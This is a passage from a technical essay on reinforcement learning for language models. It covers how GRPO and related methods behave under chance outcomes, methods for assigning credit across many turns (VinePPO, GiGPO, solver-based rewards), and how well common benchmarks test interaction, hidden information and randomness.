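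Subtracting the group's mean preserves the direction of this lead, but dividing by the standard deviation can reverse it. In a group of two, the division turns the higher score into +1 and the lower into −1, whatever the margin. The 90% prediction scores higher 80% of the time, so its expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and training pushes the model toward overconfidence.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found this effect in practice. On synthetic data, GRPO drove predictions to the lowest or highest probability available. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division. They also trained Qwen3-4B on results from real gene experiments, where the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

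Both versions were about equally accurate on the gene data (67% and 68%) when the researchers counted only whether each prediction fell on the right side of 50%. A benchmark that scores only yes-or-no answers would have missed the difference between them. That difference also wouldn't arise on a problem whose correct answer is fixed, because a right answer doesn't need hedging. Training methods that work well on mathematics can therefore have faults that appear only when outcomes are random.

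### Keeping only the lucky runs

Filtered fine-tuning, which keeps a model's successful runs and trains on them, works reasonably well despite luck when rewards are binary. If the model tries two actions equally often, and they succeed 60% and 50% of the time, they appear in the kept runs in a ratio of six to five, so training still makes the better action more likely.

Keeping only the top-scoring runs under a graded reward is riskier. Suppose one action always earns 0.6, while another is a gamble that earns 1 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. The sure action is better, with an average of 0.6 against 0.4. Suppose a model tries each action five times, and the gamble earns 1 twice. If the trainer keeps the best two of the ten runs, both will be lucky gambles, and fine-tuning on them will teach the model to prefer the gamble.

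GRPO uses all ten runs. Their mean is 0.5, so each sure run is 0.1 above it, the two winning gambles are 0.5 above it, and the three losing gambles are 0.5 below it. These differences add up to +0.5 for the sure runs and −0.5 for the gambles, so the update favors the sure action. Dividing all ten differences by the same standard deviation doesn't change their signs. The update favors the sure action because of the losing gambles, which the filter throws away.

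Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyzed this failure in methods outside language modeling. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded episodes to predict which action usually preceded a given total reward. The user then specifies a high reward and takes the predicted action. In their gambling task, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. Among the recorded episodes with a reward of 1, a third came from a gamble whose average reward is −2.5. Copying the actions in those episodes therefore gives an average reward of (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17, however much data the method has.

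On the gambling task, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02, while a method that estimates average returns scored the maximum of 1. Paster and colleagues fixed the problem by grouping episodes by what the agent did and replacing each episode's reward with its group's average. Their method also scored 1, and it raised the best result on Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent from 0.80 to 0.99.

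They say that most benchmarks in their field were deterministic or nearly so, which had concealed the weakness. In a deterministic task, copying the most successful episode is safe because the same actions will work again. This is good evidence that a training method can do well on deterministic benchmarks for years and still have a serious fault.

### Rewards read from log-probabilities

Some methods for judging single steps depend on determinism more directly. After reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, there are two versions of a model, the trained policy π* and the reference copy π_ref. One can compare the probabilities they give to an action a in state s:

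β log [ π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ]

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The quantity is positive if training made the action more probable, so it can look like a reward for that step.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show that if the trained policy is optimal for its objective, this quantity equals the action's advantage. (The values behind this advantage also take the penalty into account.) In the earlier example of the dropped minus sign, the advantages of all the steps added up to the final reward minus the starting value. This worked because only the model's own choices could change the value. When transitions are random, chance changes it too, and the sum for an episode becomes:

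total reward = V(s_0) + sum of advantages + sum of luck

The luck at each step is the value of the state that came next minus the average value of the states that could have come next. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent earns 1 or 0, and nothing the agent does can affect the result. The value before the toss is 0.5. Every action has an advantage of 0, so there is no reason for training to change the actions' probabilities. The final reward is still 1 or 0, so the luck is +0.5 or −0.5. The two models' probabilities for the agent's actions contain no information about how the coin landed.

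When transitions are deterministic, the luck terms are all zero, so the log-probabilities determine the total reward up to an additive term, V(s_0), which is the same for every answer to a prompt. Formulas that compute rewards from log-probabilities rely on this.

Oh and colleagues argue that the advantage is a more useful measure of an agent's steps than the reward, because the advantage leaves out luck and the difficulty of the situation. In their tests on agent benchmarks, the advantage outperformed scores based on the model's confidence. However, their proof requires an optimal policy, which real training only approximates.

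### RAGEN: four tasks, different kinds of chance

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *RAGEN* to study training language models in stochastic, multi-turn environments. Two of their four tasks involve chance, and only one of those has more than one decision.

| Task | What the agent does | Role of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Chooses once between two arms | One arm always pays 0.15, while the other pays 1 a quarter of the time |
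| Sokoban | Pushes a box to its target in up to 10 moves | None |
| Frozen Lake | Crosses ice with holes in it in up to 10 moves | A move goes as intended a third of the time and slips sideways otherwise |
| WebShop | Searches a simulated shop and buys a product | None |

In the Bandit task, the risky arm has the higher average reward, 0.25 against 0.15, but it gives no reward three times out of four. In a group of two rollouts with one pull of each arm, the safe arm scores higher 75% of the time, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation would favor the worse arm. Wang, Wang and colleagues used groups of 16, and in a group of that size split evenly between the arms, the average update favors the risky arm.

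Most of the experiments used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. On Bandit and Sokoban, its results improved early in training and then collapsed, a failure that Wang, Wang and colleagues call the *Echo Trap*. The model's reasoning starts out varied, then narrows to a few repeated phrases that earned rewards earlier. On Bandit, the average length of its reasoning fell from 66 tokens to about 18 over 200 training steps. On WebShop, a model with 3 billion parameters improved without collapsing.

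On Frozen Lake with Proximal Policy Optimization, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed 50 steps later. The researchers therefore tried training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. Keeping the top 75% of them postponed the collapse on Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. Their full remedy, StarPO-S, also removes the penalty for drift and lets the model move further toward successful rollouts in a single update.

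After training, the small model scored 20.7% on Sokoban and 21.5% on Frozen Lake, while GPT-4o, which was not trained on the tasks, scored 27.7% and 26.6%. The small model's scores also appear in an experiment that trained it only on Sokoban, so its Frozen Lake score seems to measure transfer. Even a perfect player would often slip or run out of moves on Frozen Lake, so neither model's score there should be compared with 100%.

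These tasks cannot isolate the effect of randomness, because they also differ in length, rewards and use of language. Sokoban has no randomness, yet training on it went wrong earliest, at around step 10, so randomness isn't necessary for the collapse. Proximal Policy Optimization was more stable than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, but less stable on Frozen Lake. Wang, Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that slippery ice makes the value of a position hard to estimate, but this explains only one result on one task.

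The harness also limits what the Frozen Lake results can show about reacting. The model could choose up to five moves per turn and saw their outcomes only afterward. A model that uses all five moves is following a short fixed plan, and the chance that every move goes as intended is (1/3)^5, or about 0.4%.

### The successor

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to seven tasks, including mathematics, code and web search, but its summary marks only Frozen Lake as stochastic. It also made the ice much less slippery, so that a move now goes as intended 98% of the time. The probability that ten moves in a row all go as intended is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so an agent that memorized a good route and ignored what happened would usually succeed. The baseline model, with 3 billion parameters, reached 67.0% on Frozen Lake and only 12.9% on Sokoban, which has no randomness.

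Wang, Gui and colleagues' main finding is a failure called *template collapse*, in which a model's reasoning still varies between attempts at the same problem but no longer depends on which problem the model faces. To detect this, they test whether the model can match a piece of reasoning to the prompt that produced it. They trace the failure to prompts on which all the rollouts earn similar rewards, where the update mostly reflects general terms such as the penalty for drift.

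The remedy again favors prompts with varied rewards. It raised the baseline's best Sokoban score by 16 points. On Frozen Lake, it added 10.9 points with Proximal Policy Optimization but lowered the score by 3 points with GRPO. Varied rewards are a less reliable guide when outcomes are random, because luck also produces variation. A prompt where the model always does the same thing but slips half the time looks as informative as one where half its attempts were better than the others.

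One experiment varied randomness within a single task, training models on Frozen Lake at several levels from 0% to 100%. As randomness rose, success fell and the models' reasoning depended less on the prompt. Filtering clearly helped up to 50% randomness, but its advantage disappeared at 80% and above.

This comes closer to isolating randomness than any comparison between tasks, but the fall in success has two possible causes. More randomness makes training updates noisier and lowers the score that even the best possible policy could reach. Comparing each trained model with that policy at the same level of randomness would separate the two causes.

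### The case for determinism

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that agents need more determinism. It calls several well-known agent benchmarks partially stochastic, including WebArena (tasks on simulated websites), OSWorld (tasks on a computer desktop) and SWE-bench, because web pages change between runs and online services vary in their responses. In the paper's view, this variation is catastrophic for plans with many steps. Retrying and replanning help, but they use up a limited budget.

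Berseth, by contrast, calls SWE-bench fully deterministic. The two descriptions are compatible, because runs can vary for reasons that are not part of the task. If a test occasionally fails because a server is slow, the score becomes noisier, but the agent has no contingency to plan for. Removing that kind of randomness therefore removes nothing relevant to the criticism.

One practical advantage of determinism is that scores are reproducible. If an agent passes each of 100 tasks with a probability of one half, its score has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two equally good agents' scores has a standard error of about 7 points. In a deterministic environment, the only noise comes from the model's sampling, which a tester can control.

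Deterministic environments are also easy to reset. GRPO needs many rollouts from the same starting point, and a trainer can return to any later point by replaying the actions that led there. On a live website, the agent may have bought the last item in stock during an earlier rollout, so later rollouts can't start from the same state.

Determinism also gives a cleaner training signal, since trying each action once can be enough to tell which is better, while random outcomes might require hundreds of trials. This is a reason to remove nondeterministic tasks from an agent's training set.

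These advantages don't require an environment that the agent can predict. A simulator can draw its random events from a seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random draws. The trainer can then repeat an episode exactly, while the agent, which doesn't know the seed, still has to react to whatever happens. The seed is the η in Zhu and colleagues' formula. This method doesn't work for live services, which have no seed to set. Even in a simulator, two rollouts with the same seed may get different random events once the agent acts differently, if one rollout uses up random numbers faster than the other. Still, reproducibility is a weak reason to leave chance out of a simulated task.

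Designers of interactive environments often leave out chance anyway. The search and shopping tasks in *RAGEN-2* take several turns but are deterministic. *AgentGym-RL*, a framework for training agents on websites, searches, games and simulated science experiments, defines its tasks as a POMDP with a deterministic transition function. A task can have hidden information and still be deterministic, as in the door problem, which has a hidden fact and no later surprises. But the definition simplifies some of these tasks, because the framework includes WebArena, which *Grounded Scaling* lists as partially stochastic. Replacing mathematics problems with environments like these would add turns and hidden information, but it might not add chance events.

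## Credit assignment across many turns

Credit assignment is a problem for the training algorithm, whereas horizon, hidden information and chance are features of the task. The algorithm gets one reward for the whole episode and has to set how strongly to reinforce each turn. A model taking a test with its parameters fixed doesn't have this problem, although it may do something similar when it works out which of its edits broke a program. So when Berseth contrasts the usual benchmarks with tasks that require credit assignment, the complaint is mostly about what these benchmarks can show about training methods.

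### Four runs of five turns

Suppose an agent has to change the delivery address on a customer's order. It finds the customer, opens the order, checks that the parcel has not left, enters the new address and confirms. One of four rollouts has no mistakes and earns 1. The other three each have one mistake, at the second, third and fourth turn respectively, and earn 0. GRPO gives every turn of the successful run an advantage of 1.73 and every turn of the failed runs −0.58. The failed runs contain twelve correct turns and three mistakes, and the update penalizes all fifteen equally.

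Averaging across runs undoes much of this. All four runs found the customer correctly, and the advantages for that turn (1.73 once and −0.58 three times) add up to zero. Three runs took the correct action on the third turn, but only one of them succeeded. The average advantage of that action is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) / 3 = +0.19, compared with −0.58 for the mistake, so the update favors the correct action wherever the runs differed.

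In real groups, the successful run often also differs from the others in ways that did not affect the outcome, such as a politer message to the customer, and those differences get credit too. More rollouts average out such coincidences, but the number needed grows with the length of the episode. Suppose the reward is the share of turns that went right, and the model gets each turn right half the time. In a five-turn episode, one turn changes the reward by 0.2, and the variation from the other four turns has a standard deviation of 0.2. In a 100-turn episode, one turn changes the reward by 0.01, and the variation from the other turns has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The noise is then five times as large as the signal instead of equal to it, so the trainer needs about 25 times as many rollouts to see the effect of one turn equally clearly.

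Learning is harder when a task requires every turn to be right. A model that succeeds in a quarter of five-turn episodes gets each turn right about 76% of the time. With the same reliability per turn, it would complete only one 20-turn episode in 256, and 97% of groups of eight episodes would contain no success and so provide no training signal.

Zhang writes that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one, but says elsewhere in the same survey that there is no universal multiplier for the horizon. The second claim is easier to defend, because the penalty depends on how the turns combine to produce the reward.

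### What a single total can reveal

Learning theorists have asked how many more episodes a learner needs if it sees only the total reward (an outcome reward) instead of the reward for each step (a process reward). Older analyses suggested that this number could grow exponentially with the horizon. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that it grows only polynomially under a standard assumption about the data.

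A driver who logs only total journey times can illustrate the idea behind the proof. Every route reaches the same square by road A or B and leaves it by road C or D. A then C takes 30 minutes, A then D takes 35, B then C takes 40, and B then D takes 45. The driver can work out from these totals that B is 10 minutes slower than A and D is 5 minutes slower than C. If the log contained only A–C and B–D, the driver could not tell which half of the journey made B–D slower.

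Jia and colleagues turn this into a general method. The learner fits a reward function for single steps so that its sums match the recorded totals, and then hands the estimated step rewards to any algorithm that needs them. When it uses these estimates to predict the total reward of some policy, the error is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded episodes, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. The coefficient C measures coverage. For each action in each state, one divides how often the policy would take it by how often it occurs in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios.

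The data must include, reasonably often, every choice the policy would make in every situation it would meet, but it need not include every combination of those choices. Suppose a route passes 20 junctions, each with two exits that lead to the same next junction, and the recorded driver chose exits at random. Each exit then appears in half the episodes, so C is 2, although any given sequence of 20 exits appears on average once in 1,048,576 episodes.

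A polynomial bound can still require a large number of episodes. With H^(3/2) in the error, where H is the number of turns, the number of episodes that guarantees a given accuracy grows with H³, so going from 5 to 100 turns multiplies it by 8,000. Many tasks won't reach this upper limit, but it is high enough that process rewards could still help considerably in practice.

The result is also less useful for written answers than it might seem. In the token-level MDP, different beginnings never lead to the same state, and Jia and colleagues point out that covering states and actions then amounts to covering whole episodes. In the example with 20 binary choices, C rises from 2 to more than a million. Outcome rewards still work well in mathematics, probably because a pretrained model's usual samples already include good answers. The theorem is more informative about interactive tasks in which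 different histories lead to the same state, as when two orders of moves produce the same Sokoban board.

### When the total hides too much

Jia and colleagues assume that someone has already collected the episodes. An agent that learns by acting must also find the informative ones. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. The number of episodes their algorithm requires grows as H³/ε², multiplied by factors for coverage and for the complexity of the functions it has to learn. Here ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy.

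Their guarantee assumes *coverability*, which means that one fixed mixture of situations and actions represents reasonably well what any candidate policy might encounter. It also assumes that the learner's candidate functions include good approximations of the true rewards and values, and can represent the result of looking one step ahead. If transitions are deterministic, the look-ahead requirement disappears and a simpler algorithm suffices. Text generation with deterministic transitions benefits from this, but coverability is still a problem because its states form a tree.

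Chen and colleagues also construct a task where learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more episodes than learning from per-step rewards. The task has only two steps, and the learner knows the transition rules in advance. Each step's reward depends on a weighted sum of d features, passed through a fixed curve. A learner that sees both rewards needs about d²/ε² episodes, while one that sees only their sum needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Doubling d therefore multiplies the first number by four but roughly squares the second. With only two steps, a long horizon can't explain this gap, so adding the two rewards together must lose nearly all the information they carry separately.

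This separation cannot arise in a mathematics problem with one check at the end, or in an interactive task scored only on whether it succeeded. Neither task gives a reward before the end, so the "process" data and the "outcome" data are identical. The separation matters for tasks that do give rewards along the way, such as the seven-period budget task described earlier. A designer who knows the score for each period but reports only the sum may be discarding information that the learner badly needs.

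In practice, people who train language models usually use "process rewards" to mean scores for how promising a step looks. Jia and colleagues prove that any policy's advantage function can safely supply these scores, because the policy that maximizes the total of these advantages also maximizes the original reward. Scoring each step by the chance of success after it can favor a policy that does not maximize the original reward.

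Suppose the model has two moves left in a game it currently wins 30% of the time. After move A, it wins 60% of the time whatever it does next. After move B, one reply wins for certain, but the model usually overlooks it and wins only 10% of the time. If the trainer rewards each move with the model's chance of winning afterward, A earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 in total and B followed by the winning reply earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the reward favors A. If the trainer instead rewards each move with the change in that chance, A earns 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 and B followed by the winning reply earns −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, so the reward favors the plan that always wins.

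### What interaction changes

Working out how much an action changed the chance of success requires knowing what would have happened after a different action. Zhang reviews 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, up to July 2026, and lists six conditions that make this difficult. The last column shows how many of 42 closely examined methods try to deal with each condition. These counts reflect what researchers have worked on, not how common the conditions are.

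| Condition | Why it makes credit hard to assign | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Transition non-closure | The same text can lead to different results, for example because a website has changed | 24 |
| Partial observability | The record omits facts that affected the outcome | 10 |
| Limited replay | The trainer cannot return to an earlier point and try something else | 19 |
| Heterogeneous actions | A search, a payment and a message to a colleague are not comparable units | 20 |
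| Weak local verifiability | No reliable check exists for whether an action was good at the time | 32 |
| Agent coupling | Changing one agent's action also changes what other agents do | 7 |

The cleanest way to measure an action's effect is to compare it with an alternative taken from the same saved state. The trainer saves the environment just before the action, runs the episode to the end, then restores the saved state and runs the episode again with the alternative action, using the same policy and scoring. Zhang shows that the difference in reward, averaged over many such pairs, is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. The estimate depends on the chosen alternative and on how the agent behaves afterward. For example, an excellent opening move may have no measurable effect if the agent never takes advantage of it.

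Without restoring the state, we may not be able to tell from the record even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's example can be adapted to the drive to the station. A logbook shows that the driver took the bridge on half the days and the tunnel on the others, and always caught the train. The driver chose the route after listening to the radio, but the logbook doesn't include this. Perhaps the tunnel is always clear, while the bridge is clear only on the days when the driver took it. The tunnel is then the better choice, because it works every day and the bridge works only half the time. Or perhaps the bridge is always clear and the tunnel is clear only on the days when the driver took it, in which case the bridge is better by the same margin. Both possibilities produce the same logbook, so no method that uses only the logbook can tell them apart.

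The ambiguity arises because the driver acted on information that the logbook omits. This is less of a problem when a model trains on its own attempts, because the trainer has everything the model saw, and the random numbers that decide between two actions are independent of the hidden facts. With enough rollouts, the averages show which action works better. The problem returns if the trainer uses records of what other people did, or compares turns while ignoring part of what the model had seen.

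### Trying out continuations

Text is easy to restore. A trainer can feed an unfinished answer back to the model and let it continue as often as it likes. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to measure the value of each partial answer:

1. The model writes an answer, and the trainer divides it into reasoning steps.
2. At the start of each step, the trainer feeds the text so far back to the model and samples nine continuations.
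3. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer is the estimated value at that point.
4. As in the example of the dropped minus sign, a step's advantage is the change in value, and all the tokens in the step receive it.

The continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model does not train on them directly. The estimates are unbiased but rough. When the true chance of success is one half, nine continuations give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.17. The method also takes a lot of computation, since an answer with ten steps needs about 90 continuations.

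Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy for both models on both datasets, ahead of GRPO and ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and its lead was larger on the harder MATH problems. Each round of VinePPO training took up to five times as long as a round of PPO for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger.

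The same experiments may explain why learned value estimates helped so little in Samineni and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's value network could pick the best of five possible next steps, using 256 continuations of each step to determine which was best. For most of training, the network did barely better than chance, and its estimates got worse further into an answer. If a learned estimate is this poor, its failure to beat uniform credit is little evidence about whether accurate credit would help.

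Using the method on an interactive task requires an environment that the trainer can save and restore. Live websites don't allow this, and many simulators can only be reset to the start. Kazemnejad and colleagues note this limitation in the widely used Gym interface.

### Comparing runs that reach the same state

Unlike separate written answers, separate runs of an interactive task often pass through the same state, so the actions taken from that state can be compared. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called GiGPO. It samples eight rollouts from the same start and computes the usual whole-episode advantage for each. It then finds identical states anywhere in the eight rollouts and compares the rewards that followed each action taken there. Each action's final advantage is the sum of its whole-episode advantage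 and its advantage relative to the actions taken from the same state.

The paper's example comes from WebShop, the simulated shop. In one run, the agent opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In another, it moves on to the next page of results and never finds the item. Across the two runs, the agent therefore visits the same results page three times and takes a different action each time. Suppose each turn of delay reduces a reward by 10%. If the purchase earns 1 on the fourth turn, opening the right item on the third is worth 0.9, opening the wrong item on the first is worth 0.9³ = 0.73, and moving to the next page is worth 0. Subtracting their average of 0.54 gives the three actions credits of +0.36, +0.19 and −0.54. GRPO would have given opening the right item and opening the wrong one the same credit. Opening the wrong item still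 scores above average because the agent could undo that mistake.

The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5 models, averaged over three training runs. ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, such as heating food and putting it on a table, each with up to 50 turns. The table shows the version of GiGPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and task | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
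|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 4.1 | 54.4 | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, WebShop | 5.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 14.8 | 80.4 | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, WebShop | 7.8 | 68.7 | 66.1 | 75.2 |

The gain requires no additional rollouts, and the extra calculations add about half a second to a six-minute training round. But it depends on states repeating. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the state groups contained at least two visits, partly because an inexperienced agent keeps returning to the same states. Feng and colleagues note that the method reduces to GRPO if no state repeats. This would happen with the tokens of a mathematical answer.

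Treating two visits as the same state can also be a mistake. An agent seeing a search page for the first time is in a different position from one that has already rejected everything on it, even if the page is identical. Comparing their actions ignores the history each agent acted on. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that requiring histories to match leaves 33.7% of turns in WebShop and 44.5% in ALFWorld with nothing useful to compare. They fill the gap by also crediting each turn with the difference between the average outcomes of the states before and after it. This raised success on ALFWorld from 87.8% for the best comparable method to 90.1%, and on WebShop from 67.6% to 71.5%.

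Exact repeats are even rarer on the open web, so *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) matches two searches if they return largely the same documents. The model also writes summaries that cite the earlier turns it identifies as important. A cited turn gets extra credit if similar turns were cited only in successful runs, and a larger penalty if they were cited only in failed ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test has only 83 questions, so the larger gain is about seven questions.

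### Asking a solver

For some tasks, a program can judge each action without waiting for the outcome. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-4B on three games that a conventional solver can play. An action earns +1 if the solver would choose it or rates it equally good. Any other legal action earns 0, and an illegal action earns −1.

- In Sokoban, on a 7 × 7 board with three boxes, the solver searches for the shortest solutions and accepts any move that begins one.
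- In Sudoku, with 40 empty cells, it prefers cells that have only one possible digit, then those with the fewest possibilities.
- In Minesweeper, on a 5 × 5 board with five mines, it works out the probability of a mine under each cell. It prefers moves that are certain to be right and otherwise accepts the guess with the lowest risk.

At every turn, the model proposes four actions. The trainer scores them, subtracts the average score from each, and updates the model on all four whenever the scores differ. The trainer then plays one of the best-scoring actions and moves to the next turn. No reward passes from one turn to another, so each turn is a separate contextual bandit problem, and only the solver looks ahead. The table shows the percentage of games won.

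| Player | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| GRPO | 12.2 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| VinePPO | 6.8 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Verifiable Process Rewards | 28.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| The solver itself | 100.0 | 100.0 | 78.6 |

Minesweeper best shows what scoring each action can add to scoring the outcome. The solver sees only what the player sees, so it sometimes has to guess, and it loses about a fifth of its games. A player who makes the safest possible guess and hits a mine still earns +1 for that turn, whereas an outcome reward would penalize the guess and every sound move before it.

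VinePPO probably did poorly because the model almost never won. The method measures how often the current model finishes successfully from each position, and this model won only 0.2% of its Minesweeper games. Yuan and colleagues used three continuations per position, so nearly every estimate would be zero at first and could not show which moves were better.

The comparison is weaker because the methods used unequal amounts of computation and the reported spread comes from repeated tests of one trained model, not repeated training. A solver that can grade every move could also supply moves for the model to copy, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this obvious alternative. The results also depend on the quality of the solver. When they randomly swapped the scores of good and merely legal Sokoban moves 20% of the time, the success rate fell from 28.4% to 14.6%.

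Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. A base version of the model trained only on mathematics completed 11.6% of ALFWorld tasks. Adding the three games to its training resulted in 11.0% with outcome rewards and 16.1% with solver rewards, so the extra practice helped only when the reward identified the good moves. On WebShop, solver rewards raised the partial-credit score from 32.8 to 42.0, but every version bought exactly the right product less than 2% of the time.

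Most useful tasks have no solver. For customer-service tasks with tools, Yuan and colleagues used a stronger language model in place of one and rewarded the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, for choosing the actions the stronger model would have chosen. Its success rate on held-out retail tasks rose to 55.3%, compared with 43.4% with GRPO. On telecommunications tasks, which were not in the training, it reached 22.5%, compared with 20.2% for the untrained model.

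### How far whole-episode credit goes

Uniform credit is one of the two assumptions that Samineni and colleagues criticized in *RL in Name Only?*, but it performs better in these experiments than the five-turn example might suggest. GRPO, which gives every turn in an episode the same credit, raised the larger Qwen model's score on ALFWorld from 14.8% to 77.6% with episodes of up to 50 turns. That is more than four fifths of GiGPO's improvement.

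Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025), in *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, deliberately assign credit by whole episode. Their method, MS-GRPO, shows the model only the current state at each turn and gives every turn the advantage of the complete episode. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of Frozen Lake without slipping, where reaching the goal earns 1. Its average reward rose from −0.16 to 0.57 across eight training runs. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 0.38 without this training.

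The results were much less stable on Snake, where the player steers a growing snake toward apples while a second snake moves at random. The average reward rose from −2.61 to −1.49, with a standard deviation of 1.09 between training runs, and the best run reached 0.45. A small conventional network trained with DQN scored 4.58. Dilkes and colleagues attribute the inconsistency mainly to too little exploration, and possibly also to imprecise credit. Their experiment can't separate these two causes, because DQN also differs from MS-GRPO in how it explores and in the kind of network it trains.

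### Long answers have the problem too

Mathematics benchmarks come closer to testing credit assignment than anything else on Berseth's list. Zhang estimates that a solution to a hard competition problem contains 20 to 100 reasoning steps, compared with 5 to 20 turns for an episode of ALFWorld or WebShop and 20 to more than 100 turns for a software repair. In each case, training must assign credit to every step or turn from a single reward at the end. By Zhang's estimate, a competition problem has more steps that could have decided the outcome than a WebShop episode has turns.

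Credit is also spread unevenly within an answer. When Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the steps in solutions to MATH problems, most had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one of their examples, a single step supplied the key insight, and the model always finished correctly after it. Finding that step is the same kind of problem as finding the turn at which an agent opened the wrong order. VinePPO's lead on MATH is evidence that solving this problem improves results, and that a benchmark on Berseth's list can be used to tell good credit-assignment methods from poor ones.

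The difference is therefore partly one of degree, and credit is not always easier to assign in a written problem. It is easier to assign in a shopping task than in a proof because states repeat. In mathematics, however, the trainer can branch from any point by generating some extra text, no outside event can spoil a good step, and many steps can be checked on their own. An interactive task may lack these advantages.

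A method that relies on these advantages may do worse on tasks without them. VinePPO beat GRPO on MATH and GSM8K but did worse than GRPO in all three games that Yuan and colleagues tested. This is only modest evidence, because they ran VinePPO as a baseline for their own method and used three continuations instead of nine. Still, a team choosing between the two methods on math scores alone would have picked the one that did worse in the games.

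## Which benchmarks fit the description

Berseth's description fits four of the five benchmarks it is applied to: GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and Reasoning Gym. In these, the model answers once and cannot act to get more information, and nothing random happens after the prompt. The fifth, SWE-bench, ends with a similar automatic check, but people usually run it over many turns, with a lot of information hidden from the model.

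The table below rates these five benchmarks and six others. LiveCodeBench, the collection of recent programming problems used in the code-repair experiments, is rated in its standard form, where the model submits one program per problem. RLVE is a set of 400 problem generators for training. In Terminal-Bench 2, an agent works at the command line of an isolated computer, and tests check the result. In tau2-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests while a second language model plays the customer, who can sometimes act too, for example by changing a setting on a phone. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions.

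"Hidden information" covers only facts that the agent can uncover by acting, and "binding actions" only those before the final submission.

| Benchmark | Turns | Binding actions | Hidden information | Chance | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| MATH | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| HumanEval | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| LiveCodeBench | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| Reasoning Gym | 1 | No | No | No | No |
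| RLVE | 1 | No | No | No | No |
| SWE-bench | 1 to over 100, depending on the harness and model | Few | Yes, the code and test results | Little, mainly unreliable tests | No |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Many | Some, such as overwriting the only copy of a file | Yes, the state of the computer | Little | No |
| tau2-Bench | Many | Yes, such as cancelling an order | Yes, the customer's wishes and records | Yes, the customer's replies vary | A simulated customer |
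| Agentick | Limits of 20 to 800 | In some tasks | In some tasks | In some tasks | Scripted, in 5 of 37 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Many | Some, since wasted actions lower the score | Yes, the rules and the goal | Not a stated feature | Not a stated feature |

All of the criticism applies to the first six rows. It is partly out of date for the other five benchmarks, which all have several turns and hidden information, at least in their usual form. Of these five, only tau2-Bench and parts of Agentick clearly include other agents or chance events that an agent has to respond to.

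### Four hundred environments with one turn each

A task called an "environment" may not be interactive. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifiable environment as a prompt template, a program that generates problems, and a program that scores the model's output. In one environment, the model gets a prompt to sort some generated numbers, and the scorer compares its answer with the output of a sorting program. The model cannot run code, so it has to do the sorting in its own text.

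Once the model solves 90% of the hardest problems in the current range, the generator moves on to harder ones, such as longer lists, which keeps more problems at a difficulty useful for training. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training instead raised the average by 0.49 points and used more than three times the computation.

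The generator responds to what the model does only between episodes. Each episode consists of one prompt and one answer. Zeng and colleagues write that longer lists usually require stronger "long-horizon reasoning", which is true if one measures the horizon in tokens. A developer could train a model on hundreds of such environments without giving it any interactive tasks.

### SWE-bench depends on how people run it

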